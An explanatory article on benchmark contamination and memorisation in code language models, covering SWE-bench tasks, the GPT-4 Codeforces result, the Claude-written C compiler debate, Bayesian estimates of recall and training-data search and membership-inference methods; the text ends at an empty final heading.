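# Does a correct answer show that a language model memorised a public solution?

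## How public solutions reach a model and what counts as memorising them

A language model is a program that writes text, including code, one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers train one on trillions of tokens of existing text, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until it predicts the next token well. Much of that text comes from the public internet. Many of the tasks researchers later use to test the model also come from there, which leads to a dispute about what the results mean.

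Suppose a model fixes a bug that a volunteer had already fixed, in public, in 2019. The model may have worked out the fix from the code it was given, reproduced the volunteer's fix from its weights, or done some of both. Some critics take the success as a sign that the model had stored the answer. The same doubt applies to forum questions, exam questions and mathematical problems whose answers are in print. A *public solution* is a correct answer that anyone could read before the test, whether it is a small code change, a whole project, a forum post or a proof.

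### How public code becomes training data

Much open-source software is on GitHub, a website that hosts projects as repositories, each containing a project's files and the history of changes to them. Developers of code models seldom release their training data, so open datasets show most clearly what such data contains. The largest is *The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released in 2026. Its crawler covered 224 million repositories containing 43.9 billion files, which Hugging Face filtered to produce a training set of about 4.9 trillion tokens.

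The crawler took one snapshot of each repository in its newest state, finishing in August 2025, and collected no history. The snapshots still include earlier bug fixes, because a fix from 2019 remains in the file in 2025 unless somebody has since rewritten those lines. Without the history, nothing marks the repaired code as a repair.

Other datasets contain the changes themselves. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) describes several, including CommitPack, which pairs a file's contents before and after the change for 57.7 million commits (recorded changes). The training data for StarCoder2, an earlier open code model, came partly from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, and pull requests, which are proposed changes with the conversation around them. A more recent training mix, in *OctoLong* (2026), has about 2.3 million samples of this material. Issues and pull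 requests matter more for memorisation than their number suggests, because a single document can contain both a problem and its solution.

### Why one solution occurs many times

An edit to a file usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest in place, so a fix reappears in every later version until someone overwrites it. Chopra counted these reappearances for the fixes behind SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark built from 12 Python projects. A later version counted as a carrier if it contained at least 90% of the fix's substantive added lines word for word. The median fix had 18 carriers on the project's main line of development, and 24 with other branches included. These numbers apply in full only to a dataset that includes the history, because a snapshot holds just one version of each repository.

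Copies also spread between repositories. Users fork projects (make their own copies of them), programmers paste libraries into their own projects' folders, which is called vendoring, and other sites mirror popular repositories. Chopra left out all of these copies, so 18 is a lower bound for a dataset that contains them. They may be very common. Chopra cites an earlier survey by Lopes and colleagues in which 70% of GitHub files were clones of other files.

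Some copies appear outside code files. Release notes describe what a new version of a library adds. Answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, contain code that their authors keep editing, and *Do Stack Overflow Answer Edits Occur Beyond Java?* (2026) tracks individual snippets through these edits. The makers of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) often post the tasks and reference answers for download, which creates another copy. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) therefore advises benchmark makers to password-protect such files, and model developers to drop any document containing a canary string, a unique marker that makes the files easy to find.

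Developers remove duplicates before training, mostly to save computing power. For its training set, Hugging Face skipped forks with fewer than five stars, grouped files whose text overlapped heavily, and kept one file per group. This reduces the number of copies, but the file kept from each group may well contain the fix. Chopra concludes that removing benchmark answers requires a separate search through every version that reaches the dataset.

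The number of copies matters because models tend to memorise repeated text more often. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) examined Python functions from the training data of an open model, OLMo-3-32B. Functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had on average 4.76 near-duplicates in that data, compared with 0.22 for functions that it did not reproduce. This is a correlation, and functions that are copied often may also be easier to guess. However, it fits older studies of ordinary text, in which memorisation rose steadily with the number of exact copies.

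### From a repository to a benchmark

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

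One of them, django-11451, shows the parts. Django is a toolkit for building websites, and the issue text complains that its login function queries the database even when the username is missing. The model receives this text and the whole Django codebase as it stood just before the repair. The repair itself, which the model does not see, is the *gold patch*, the human-written change that the benchmark treats as the reference solution. Here it adds two lines:

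```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The model also never sees the *hidden tests*. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The rest pass both before and after, and catch repairs that break something else. A model's change counts as a success only if all of these tests pass, whether or not it resembles the gold patch. Most tasks are larger than this one. The average gold patch changes 32.8 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines.

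Every task made in this way has a public solution, because the maintainers merged the fix before anyone built the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues recognised this problem and pointed out that the same procedure could collect issues newer than a model's *training cut-off*, the date when its training data ends.

Two descendants of SWE-bench come up often in the dispute. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026, partly because of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name with longer tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those public tasks are broken and withdraws an earlier recommendation to use them.

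Deng and colleagues drew the public tasks from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They reasoned that companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. These licences probably keep less code out of training data than that reasoning suggests. Hugging Face also excludes copyleft files, but it determines a file's licence from the licence documents in the surrounding folders, so it would miss a copyleft file that someone has pasted into a permissively licensed project.

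### Rebuilding whole programs

Newer benchmarks require far more than a patch. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a finished program that it can run but not read, plus the user documentation. The model must write source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and with any internal design. The 200 targets range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video, and the database SQLite. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, compare the two programs' behaviour.

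*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an empty folder and a written specification, but no program to run. The model must produce a project that passes all the hidden tests. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a real GitHub repository, and the median repository has about 7,400 lines of code. The best model tested completed 67.7% of the tasks. *SWE-Recreation* (Ding, 2026) extends the idea to websites and mobile apps, with a judge model that checks each replica against a hidden list of functions.

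The public solution here is an entire repository. Yang and colleagues, like Ding and colleagues, cut the model off from the internet so that it cannot fetch the original during the test, but this does not remove anything the model stored in training. Although the specifications and tests in E2E-SWE are new, the code they describe has often been public for years.

### Exposure, memorisation, recall and look-up

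Much of the disagreement comes from conflating several different things. *Exposure* means that the public solution, or a close copy, was in the model's training data. *Contamination* is exposure to the tasks or answers of a benchmark later used to test the model. Neither term describes what the model retained, and a model cannot repeat most of what it trains on. *Memorisation* means that the weights store a specific training text, or its specific logic, so that the model can reproduce it. *Recall* means producing a solution, or details of it, from the weights rather than from the information in the task. *Look-up* means finding the solution during the test, on the web or in a stray file. It may break the rules, but it is not memorisation, and a model with no exposure could do it.

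Memorisation comes in degrees of literalness. Take an invented function that computes a delivery fee, followed by two other versions of it:

```python
# Public original (a verbatim copy is identical)
def delivery_fee(weight, zone):
    if zone == "island":
        return 7.5 + 1.2 * weight
    return 4.0 + 0.8 * weight

# Renamed copy
def delivery_fee(w, region):
    if region == "island":
        return 7.5 + 1.2 * w
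    return 4.0 + 0.8 * w

# Functional equivalent
RATES = {"island": (7.5, 1.2)}

def delivery_fee(weight, zone):
    base, per_kg = RATES.get(zone, (4.0, 0.8))
    return base + per_kg * weight
```

All three charge the same fee for the same parcel. A search for identical text finds only verbatim copies, so researchers also count *near-verbatim* copies. Meeus and colleagues identify these using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four tokens, with a threshold of 0.75. In a function this short, renaming two variables lowers the score well below that threshold, even though a teacher would still consider the result copied.

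*Functional memorisation* covers what such a threshold misses: the model reproduces the specific behaviour of a piece of training code in different wording or structure. To measure it, Meeus and colleagues have a coding agent run the training function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compute

similarity = (inputs on which both behave identically) ÷ (inputs tried)

Identical behaviour includes return values, error messages and changes to files. A function counts as functionally memorised if the similarity is at least 0.8, BLEU is below 0.75, and a *reference model* fails to reach 0.8 from the same prompt. A reference model is as similar as possible to the model under study but was not trained on the source in question. At most a few per cent of the sampled functions met all three conditions.

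### Memory of a solution and knowledge of a craft

The reference model is there because equivalent code is often no evidence of copying. If a hundred programmers each wrote a function that returns the largest number in a list, most of the functions would behave identically, and many would be the same text. The delivery fee is different because nothing in the function's name or inputs implies 7.5 or 1.2. A model that produces those numbers without seeing them in the task must have got them from somewhere else. The two-line check in django-11451 is closer to the list example, since leaving a function early when an input is missing is routine.

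Familiarity with a particular project falls between memory of one solution and general skill. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) separates "instance-specific" memorisation, which concerns individual benchmark tasks, from "repository-bias" memorisation, in which a model does better on the benchmark's 12 projects than on other popular ones. The distinction is useful, but the second label stretches the meaning of "memorisation". A model that can name the file containing Django's login code has learned something useful that every regular Django contributor also knows. This familiarity makes the benchmark score a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar projects, but it doesn't show that the model has stored an answer.

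Some cases are still hard to classify. The hidden tests for the task django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly call for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning and placed it at around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Anyone can now learn this from the release notes, but the task is set before that release, when the parameter did not yet exist. The model was therefore recalling a detail of the public solution, though it could have done so without having memorised the patch.

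## Whether a correct answer is itself evidence of memorisation

People who take a correct answer as a sign of memorisation rarely set out every step of their reasoning. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A correct solution to the task was public before the model's training cut-off.
2. The developers trained the model on a large share of all public code, so the training data very probably contained that solution.
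3. The model produced a correct solution.
4. A model that has trained on a solution is far more likely to reach it by recall than by working it out.

Therefore, the model probably recalled the solution.

Anyone can check the dates and the test result, and it is safe to assume that the model saw the solution in training if the repository is popular. The dispute is about premise 4, which people usually leave unstated. The conclusion depends on it, because a model can train on a solution and still be able to solve the problem without recalling it.

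Two observations support premise 4. First, models can reproduce training text word for word. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini led some of the first papers to demonstrate this. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), he worries about how lawyers use those papers, citing them as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they don't. The papers prove that recall happens, but not that it explains any particular answer. Second, some models fail on tasks that look as easy as ones they solve but have no public solution in their training data. The best-known early example involved GPT-4.

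### GPT-4 on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and keeps the old problems online. In 2023 Horace He, a programmer, pointed out that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported this result in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and looked more closely at the weeks around the training cut-off. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 and solved none published after 12 September. They concluded that the model had memorised solutions, or enough of each solution to fill in the rest.

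Luck is a very unlikely explanation. If old and new problems were equally hard for the model and it solved ten of the twenty, the chance that all ten would be old is 1 in 184,756. Contest problems may have become harder over the years, which could explain part of He's result, but they can hardly have become that much harder within a week. The weakness of both tests is that they were informal. He's test used only twenty problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave no counts for theirs. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) and *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) later compared results by date more systematically.

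This argument is much better than the bare one because it uses failures as well as successes. Ten correct answers to old problems could have come from a model that solves any easy problem. GPT-4's failures on new problems ruled that out, so exposure was the most likely reason for its success on the old ones. The support for premise 4 is therefore specific to GPT-4 and these problems, and does not apply to a later model that solves new problems as often as old ones.

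Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and it produced a link to the contest with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link. But a model can memorise where a problem appeared without memorising its solution. They add that "memorization is a spectrum", because a model that wasn't trained on a particular exam question was still trained on similar ones, and can answer with shallower reasoning than a human candidate would need. This claim is weaker than premise 4 and harder to test, since almost every task resembles something in the training data.

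### The C compiler that Claude agents wrote

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel for three families of processor. Carlini called this a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. Programmers normally use that term when the people writing the new code have never seen the old code, but the leading open-source C compilers, GCC and Clang, have been public for many years, and Claude had almost certainly trained on them.

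The critic mhoye mocked the project on social media for having every version of GCC in its training data and then correcting its output by testing it against GCC. The critic joked that, by that standard, copying GCC's source code with a single command and compiling it would produce a new compiler that passes all of GCC's tests.

The joke combines two complaints, and the one about testing is unrelated to memorisation. Carlini's test program compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC and the remaining files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built. This helped the agents find their bugs, but they still had to work out how to fix them.

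Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, the set of compiler components on which Clang is built, agrees with the critics that Claude drew on existing compilers from memory. He writes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of GCC and LLVM into Rust. His evidence is a very similar design, including LLVM's own names for some operations, and other people's reports of standard headers and utility code that closely resemble existing versions. The names show that Claude knew LLVM's design, but it could have learned that from documentation and textbooks. The headers are better evidence of copying, though they are a small part of a compiler. Lattner gives no side-by-side comparison that would establish large-scale translation. Although he agrees with the critics about the facts, he finds their criticism "ridiculous" because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.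 This defends learning from earlier work but leaves open how much Claude copied.

In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, says the code was so well organised that he at first thought it must be pieces of existing compilers. He searched for some of its comments and found no matches. Waldek Hebisch (2026), in a reply on the newsgroup comp.compilers, objected that a purely mechanical process can rename variables and rearrange control structures, so a copy need not look like the original. He also thought that there are only a few sensible ways to organise a compiler at the top level. If he is right on both points, neither a failed search nor a familiar design gives much evidence about whether the model copied existing code.

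The mistakes in Claude's compiler are more informative. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random programs, found 11 bugs in the compiler. Most were mistakes that a person might make after reading the C standard carelessly, and he does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC. A faithful translation of GCC would have handled these cases correctly. Claude could still have translated GCC loosely or drawn on a cruder compiler. Regehr points out that models have many C compilers in their training data and translate ideas well between programming languages.

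Regehr then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repair the bugs, giving it only two good compilers for reference and a short failing program for each bug. After the repairs, about 400,000 further random tests found no errors. The code was only weeks old, so Codex could not have memorised these fixes. This shows that a model of the same period could do difficult compiler work without a public solution, though it doesn't show how Claude wrote the compiler.

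The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, saw evidence against memorisation in the agents' failure to produce a working assembler, the component that turns assembly code into machine code. He argued that writing one is mechanical work with many public examples, so a model that simply decompressed its training data should have managed it easily. But Carlini says the assembler was among the last parts the agents started, and that it was buggy rather than absent. Three days after his post, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) listed an assembler among the parts Claude had written from scratch, so the agents may just have needed more time.

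antirez also ran an experiment. He had Claude write an emulator for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, with documentation but without internet access. In under half an hour it produced about 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding test programs. It added the instructions group by group and fixed bugs along the way, which does not look like printing out a stored program, although it could have recalled the pieces one at a time. antirez mentions a comparison he had no time for: repeating the task without the documentation. If Claude still succeeded, it would have to be using knowledge from its weights, but that knowledge could be facts about the Z80 rather than the code of another emulator.

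Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. GCC was public throughout, so exposure to it alone was not enough. A defender of premise 4 could reply that Opus 4.6 remembers more than its predecessors, and Carlini's account does not rule that out.

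### Four questions instead of one

The participants in this dispute often answer different questions. Lattner's remark about training data concerns exposure, while the failed assembler is supposed to tell us how the model works. "Did it memorise the answer?" can mean any of these:

1. Was the model exposed to the public solution?
2. Can the model recall the solution?
3. Did it use that recall in the run in question?
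4. Would it have failed without it?

A language model can't necessarily reproduce what it was trained on. All the functions that Meeus and colleagues sampled came from the training data of the model they studied, but the model could reproduce only a small share of them.

A model that can recall a solution does not necessarily use it, either. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 directly for the fix to django-11451, the model wrote the two-line check from memory. But in an ordinary run on that task, it has the whole codebase and a bug report that names the function and describes the missing username, so it could write the same check by reading the code.

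A model may also use a memory without needing it. For example, it may remember which file the maintainers changed and go straight there, when it would have found the file anyway by searching. To show that the model needed the memory, we have to know what would have happened without it, which we cannot learn from a single run. Whether the model needed the memory is what matters most for a benchmark score, because a success that it would have achieved anyway does not inflate the score.

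If a model that answered correctly would have failed without recall, it must have recalled the solution or the decisive part of it. Its training data must then have contained that part, though the source could have been a forum post or release notes rather than the patch.

### How much a success should change the estimate

Probability theory shows how far a success on its own can take us. Take 1,000 runs in which the model recalls the solution 300 times, a prior probability of 0.3. Suppose that it succeeds in 95% of the runs with recall and in 60% of the runs without. That gives 285 successes with recall and 420 without, so

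P(recall given success) = 285 ÷ (285 + 420) ≈ 0.40

The success has moved the probability of recall only from 0.3 to 0.4. Now suppose that the task is nearly impossible to solve from what the model is given, and that only 2% of the runs without recall succeed. These now contribute 14 successes instead of 420:

P(recall given success) = 285 ÷ (285 + 14) ≈ 0.95

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two success rates. Success is about 1.6 times as likely with recall as without it in the easier task, and 47.5 times as likely in the harder one. The table gives the probability of recall after a success for other starting points, keeping the success rate with recall at 0.95.

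| Prior probability of recall | Success rate without recall: 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In the 0.6 column, a correct answer changes people's estimates of recall only a little. Someone who thought recall unlikely still does, and someone who expected it feels confirmed.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how many successes depended on recall. On the easier task, about 180 of the 300 runs with recall would have succeeded without it. Assuming that recall never makes a run fail, the other 105 successes in those runs depended on it, which is 15% of all 705 successes. On the near-impossible task, the share is 93%.

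A correct answer is strong evidence of recall only when the model was unlikely to solve the task from the information it was given. Researchers don't observe how often the model would succeed without recall, so they have to estimate it, either from comparable models and tasks or by judging what the task description reveals.

### OpenAI's 31 near-impossible tasks

OpenAI made such judgements in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs that didn't use one particular implementation. Others checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.

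One of the flawed tasks, pylint-4551, asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it takes account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. If a model does everything the description asks but gives its function another name, it fails because the test file cannot load. In another task, sympy-18199, the tests cover three bugs in a mathematical function, only one of which is in the description.

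GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 82 flawed tasks belonged to this group and a model without recall had a 2% chance on each, it would solve fewer than two on average, so luck at that rate cannot explain 31. But the 2% might be wrong, because a task that looks impossible to a reviewer may have a natural solution that happens to pass the tests. In sympy-18199, for example, a model that rewrote the whole function to be more general could fix all three bugs without knowing about two of them. The more near-impossible tasks a model solves, the more reason there is to suspect that it memorised solutions or that the reviewers misjudged the tasks, but the count alone doesn't show which.

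OpenAI therefore looked at the model's written reasoning. Its main example is django-14725, where the task is to add a way to stop users from creating new records through formsets, which are groups of web forms for editing database records. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the `edit_only` parameter and placed it at around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

The name `edit_only` was a reasonable guess for a model to make, but not the only one. Graham's request on Django's bug tracker, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, describes the feature as an "edit only" view, and Python programmers usually join such words with an underscore. A student working on Django-based software, whose blog post *GSoC Task 6* (2019) describes the same need, also chose `edit_only`, more than three years before Django 4.1 came out. But when Rav (2016) proposed a solution to the original request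 on the Django developers' mailing list, he called the parameter `can_create`. If a model without recall had a 20% chance of choosing `edit_only` and passing, a success would raise the probability of recall from 0.3 to 0.67, rather than to 0.95.

The wording of the reasoning is stronger evidence than the name, because GPT-5.2 described `edit_only` as something Django had added, not as a name it was considering. The version number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had identified the code as a development version of 4.1 and could infer that a missing feature would arrive in that release or the next. Still, if the model were only choosing a sensible name, it would have had no reason to consider when Django had introduced it.

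The source of the memory is less clear. Django's release notes for version 4.1 (Django, 2022) name the new argument and describe what it does in one sentence. OpenAI describes the model as having information from the release notes. A model that had read only that sentence would know the name but would still have to write the code. In this run, GPT-5.2 very probably recalled a decisive detail and may well have worked out the rest. Because the request included the words "edit only", it might have succeeded without the memory.

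### Why a failure does not show that memory is absent

A model can also give a wrong answer despite having memorised most of the solution. GPT-5.2's recalled fix for django-11451 is an example. OpenAI calls it the exact gold patch, but although the two added lines are the same, the model put them in a different place. Some websites use an email address in place of a username. On these sites, Django's login function first checks whether the username is empty and, if so, looks for the email address instead. The gold patch adds its check after this step. The recalled version adds it before, so it would reject every user who logs in by email. A test of such a login would fail, even though the model had plainly memorised most of the patch.

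A model can also remember a solution and not produce it. Hebisch mentions reports that special prompts can make models repeat parts of their training code, and thinks models are very unlikely to do so by accident. A bug report may not prompt a model to reproduce a patch it has memorised. If the hidden tests are faulty, a correct solution recalled from a later version of the project may still fail them.

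All of this lowers the success rate with recall, which the calculation above set at 0.95. Suppose this rate is only 0.5 on a near-impossible task, while the rate without recall stays at 0.02. A failure then lowers the probability of recall only from 0.3 to 0.18, but a success still raises it to 0.91.

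## Testing whether the solution was in the training data

The most direct way to test whether a model was exposed to a solution is to search its training data. Outside researchers can do this only for the few models whose developers publish that data. For all other models, they have to infer exposure from the model's behaviour.

### Searching open training data

The simplest search looks through the training data for a run of words from the benchmark, often 13 in a row. Developers run such searches to remove benchmark items before training. *FLUX* (2026) reports a search of about 62 million documents, which found 243 that overlapped with nine text benchmarks. Those 243 documents contained 517 benchmark questions. The effect of these questions on a score depends on how much of the benchmark they make up, so the overlap should be measured against the size of the benchmark. The paper instead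 measures it against the size of the corpus, and calls the resulting rate of about four documents in a million negligible.

An exact search also misses a solution if someone has renamed its variables. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, therefore looked for approximate matches. They searched two open datasets, the Pile, a general text collection, and The Stack, a 2022 collection of permissively licensed code, for the reference solutions to two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. They moved a window along the training files one character at a time and scored the text in it by how few edits would turn it into the reference solution. They then ran the 500 best matches for each exercise through Dolos, a student plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores names and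 layout. They gave each match the higher of its two scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Two of the matches show why both scores were needed. One was a copy of the reference solution with nearly every line commented out. It scored 91 on text but 0 on structure, because comments are not part of the program. The other was a function, `is_simple(graph)`, that looks for repeated items the same way as the MBPP solution `test_distinct(data)`. It scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

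Counting only perfect scores, Riddell and colleagues found 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions in the Pile. In The Stack, they found 20.8% and 18.9% respectively, even though its developers had already removed text that matched either benchmark. The researchers searched only about 60 GB of The Stack's Python files, so its true figures are probably higher.

A solution can match the benchmark without anyone having copied it. The programmer who wrote `is_simple` had probably never heard of MBPP. The model was exposed to a working solution either way, but such matches show how ordinary many of these solutions are.

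Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for solutions in training data even if they shared no wording with the benchmark. They call a training item a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They used a 1% sample of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, an open model family, and all of its later training data, about 260 GB in total. They converted these texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each benchmark item, they took the 100 nearest texts in each of five datasets and asked another language model which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems.

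The paper describes these figures as lower bounds, since a deeper search would find more duplicates. However, the judge model's mistakes inflate the figures. In a manual check, it accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs, but even a few remaining errors could have a large effect because each problem had 500 candidates. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just 0.3% of pairs, more than three-quarters of the Codeforces problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of Codeforces problems whose single nearest text was a duplicate. The 100% for MBPP is still easy to believe, because its exercises include tasks such as flattening a nested list, which many programmers have written code for.

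Spiesberger and colleagues also applied several developers' published filters to the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. In one of Olmo 3's training sets, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated across 36 languages, points out that translated duplicates can also get past filters.

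Finding the solution in the training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but a search can miss a solution that is worded differently. A match is much stronger evidence of a common origin for a 30-line gold patch than for a three-line exercise, because two programmers are unlikely to write the same 30 lines independently.

### Inferring exposure from token probabilities

If researchers outside the company can't search the training data, they can try *membership inference*, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether it trained on a given text. They feed the text to the model and record the probability it gave to each token that comes next in the text. They combine these probabilities into one score and call the text "seen" if the score is above some threshold. The method assumes that training on a text raises the probability the model gives it.

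The most basic score is the average log-likelihood. For a text x of N tokens it is

L(x) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the text. Min-K% probability uses the same formula but averages only over M, the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1 ÷ |M|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for the tokens i in M

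Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives a low probability, while a memorised text contains none. As an example, we can compare a six-token line from the delivery-fee function, using invented probabilities, with a routine line from another file. K is set to a third, so Min-K% picks the two least likely of the six tokens.

| Line of code | In the training data? | Token probabilities | Average log-likelihood | Min-K% |
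|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return 7.5 + 1.2 * weight` | No | 0.9, 0.02, 0.8, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | −1.24 | −3.45 |
| `return 7.5 + 1.2 * weight` | Yes | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.29 | −0.60 |
| `for i in range(n):` | No | 0.9 for every token | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Training on the fee line makes the numbers 7.5 and 1.2 much less surprising, so both scores rise. Min-K% rises more because it leaves out the tokens that were already easy to predict. But the loop still scores higher, even though the model never saw the file it comes from. No threshold can therefore flag the exposed fee line without also flagging the loop. This is the main difficulty with testing code, because any competent model can predict much of it.

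Researchers measure how well a method works by trying it on files that they know the model did or did not see in training. The *true positive rate* is the share of seen files that the method flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unseen files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen seen file scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

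### How well membership inference works on code

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, listed 47 rules of Python syntax under which one token forces or strongly suggests another, such as the bracket that closes a list or the colon at the end of a loop header. To deal with predictable code, their method, SynPrune, drops these predictable tokens and averages over the rest. It outperformed earlier methods by an average of 15.4% across four models.

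The test's weakness is that its seen functions came from the Pile, which dates from 2021, while its unseen ones came from repositories created after 1 January 2024. Python code changed between those dates as new libraries appeared and old ones changed their interfaces. A method can therefore separate the two groups partly by the age of the code, which would not help determine whether a model had trained on a particular fix from 2019.

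Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, describe a competition designed to remove this shortcut. Contestants had to identify which source files, in five programming languages, the code model StarCoder2 had trained on. The seen files came from a subset of its published training data, and the unseen files came from The Heap, a dataset whose makers had removed anything close to a file in that training data. The organisers then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by their words alone, and kept only the files it misclassified. They write on the competition website that every method they tried did worse on these files than on a random sample.

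In the final results, all the methods that rely on output probabilities did poorly on the smaller StarCoder2 model. Average log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.594 and Min-K% had 0.597. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on that model and 0.753 on Mellum, a second model that the organisers had held back.

Dikici, Kara and colleagues (2026) built SERSEM, which gives each token a weight: 0.1 for brackets and keywords, 1 for ordinary names, 5 for text strings and formatting errors, and 10 for comments. The theory is that a model is unlikely to predict a programmer's quirks unless it has seen them. SERSEM also trains small classifiers on the activity inside the model's network, using thousands of files labelled as seen or unseen. Dikici and colleagues don't report how well the weights and the classifiers each work alone. Because the classifiers require labelled files and access to the network, the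 method can't be used on closed models, which are the ones outsiders most need it for.

The organisers' filtering also creates a problem. If only misclassified files remain, the seen files all have wording that the classifier labelled unseen, and the unseen files have wording that it labelled seen. Reversing its answers would sort them correctly. SERSEM's classifiers were trained on files from this set, so they may have learned these reversed clues as well as signs of memorisation. SERSEM's success on Mellum doesn't rule this out, because those test files went through the same kind of selection. Training a new word-only classifier on the filtered files would show how much of this clue remains, but neither team reports doing so.

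Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran that check in *OLMo-Detect*. They took texts from inside and outside the training data of OLMo 2, another open model family, and matched them by wording, and where possible by date and quality, until a fresh word-only classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart. On these texts, the best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. That method, one of the oldest and simplest, corrects for a text's predictability using how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Code was among the harder material. The average AUC across methods was 0.56 for Python and 0.59 for Java, compared with 0.71 for a set of school mathematics problems.

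Replacing the matched texts with randomly chosen ones changed the AUC of individual methods by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, it raised the basic likelihood method's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression method's by 0.31. Badly matched groups can therefore make a method's AUC too high or too low.

*What Really is a Member?* shows that somebody who can add texts to the training data can make existing tests perform well below random guessing, even when close paraphrases of a training text count as seen. This requires deliberate tampering, so it matters mostly where a developer has something to hide.

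A method that performs as well as SERSEM appears to, with an AUC of about 0.78, might flag 60% of files that were in the training data and 20% of files that were not. If a file had a 30% chance of being in the training data, a flag would raise that to 56%, which is useful but far from proof. For an old fix in a popular repository, which is very likely to have been in the training data anyway, a flag would raise the probability only from 95% to 98%.

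### Testing a whole benchmark at once

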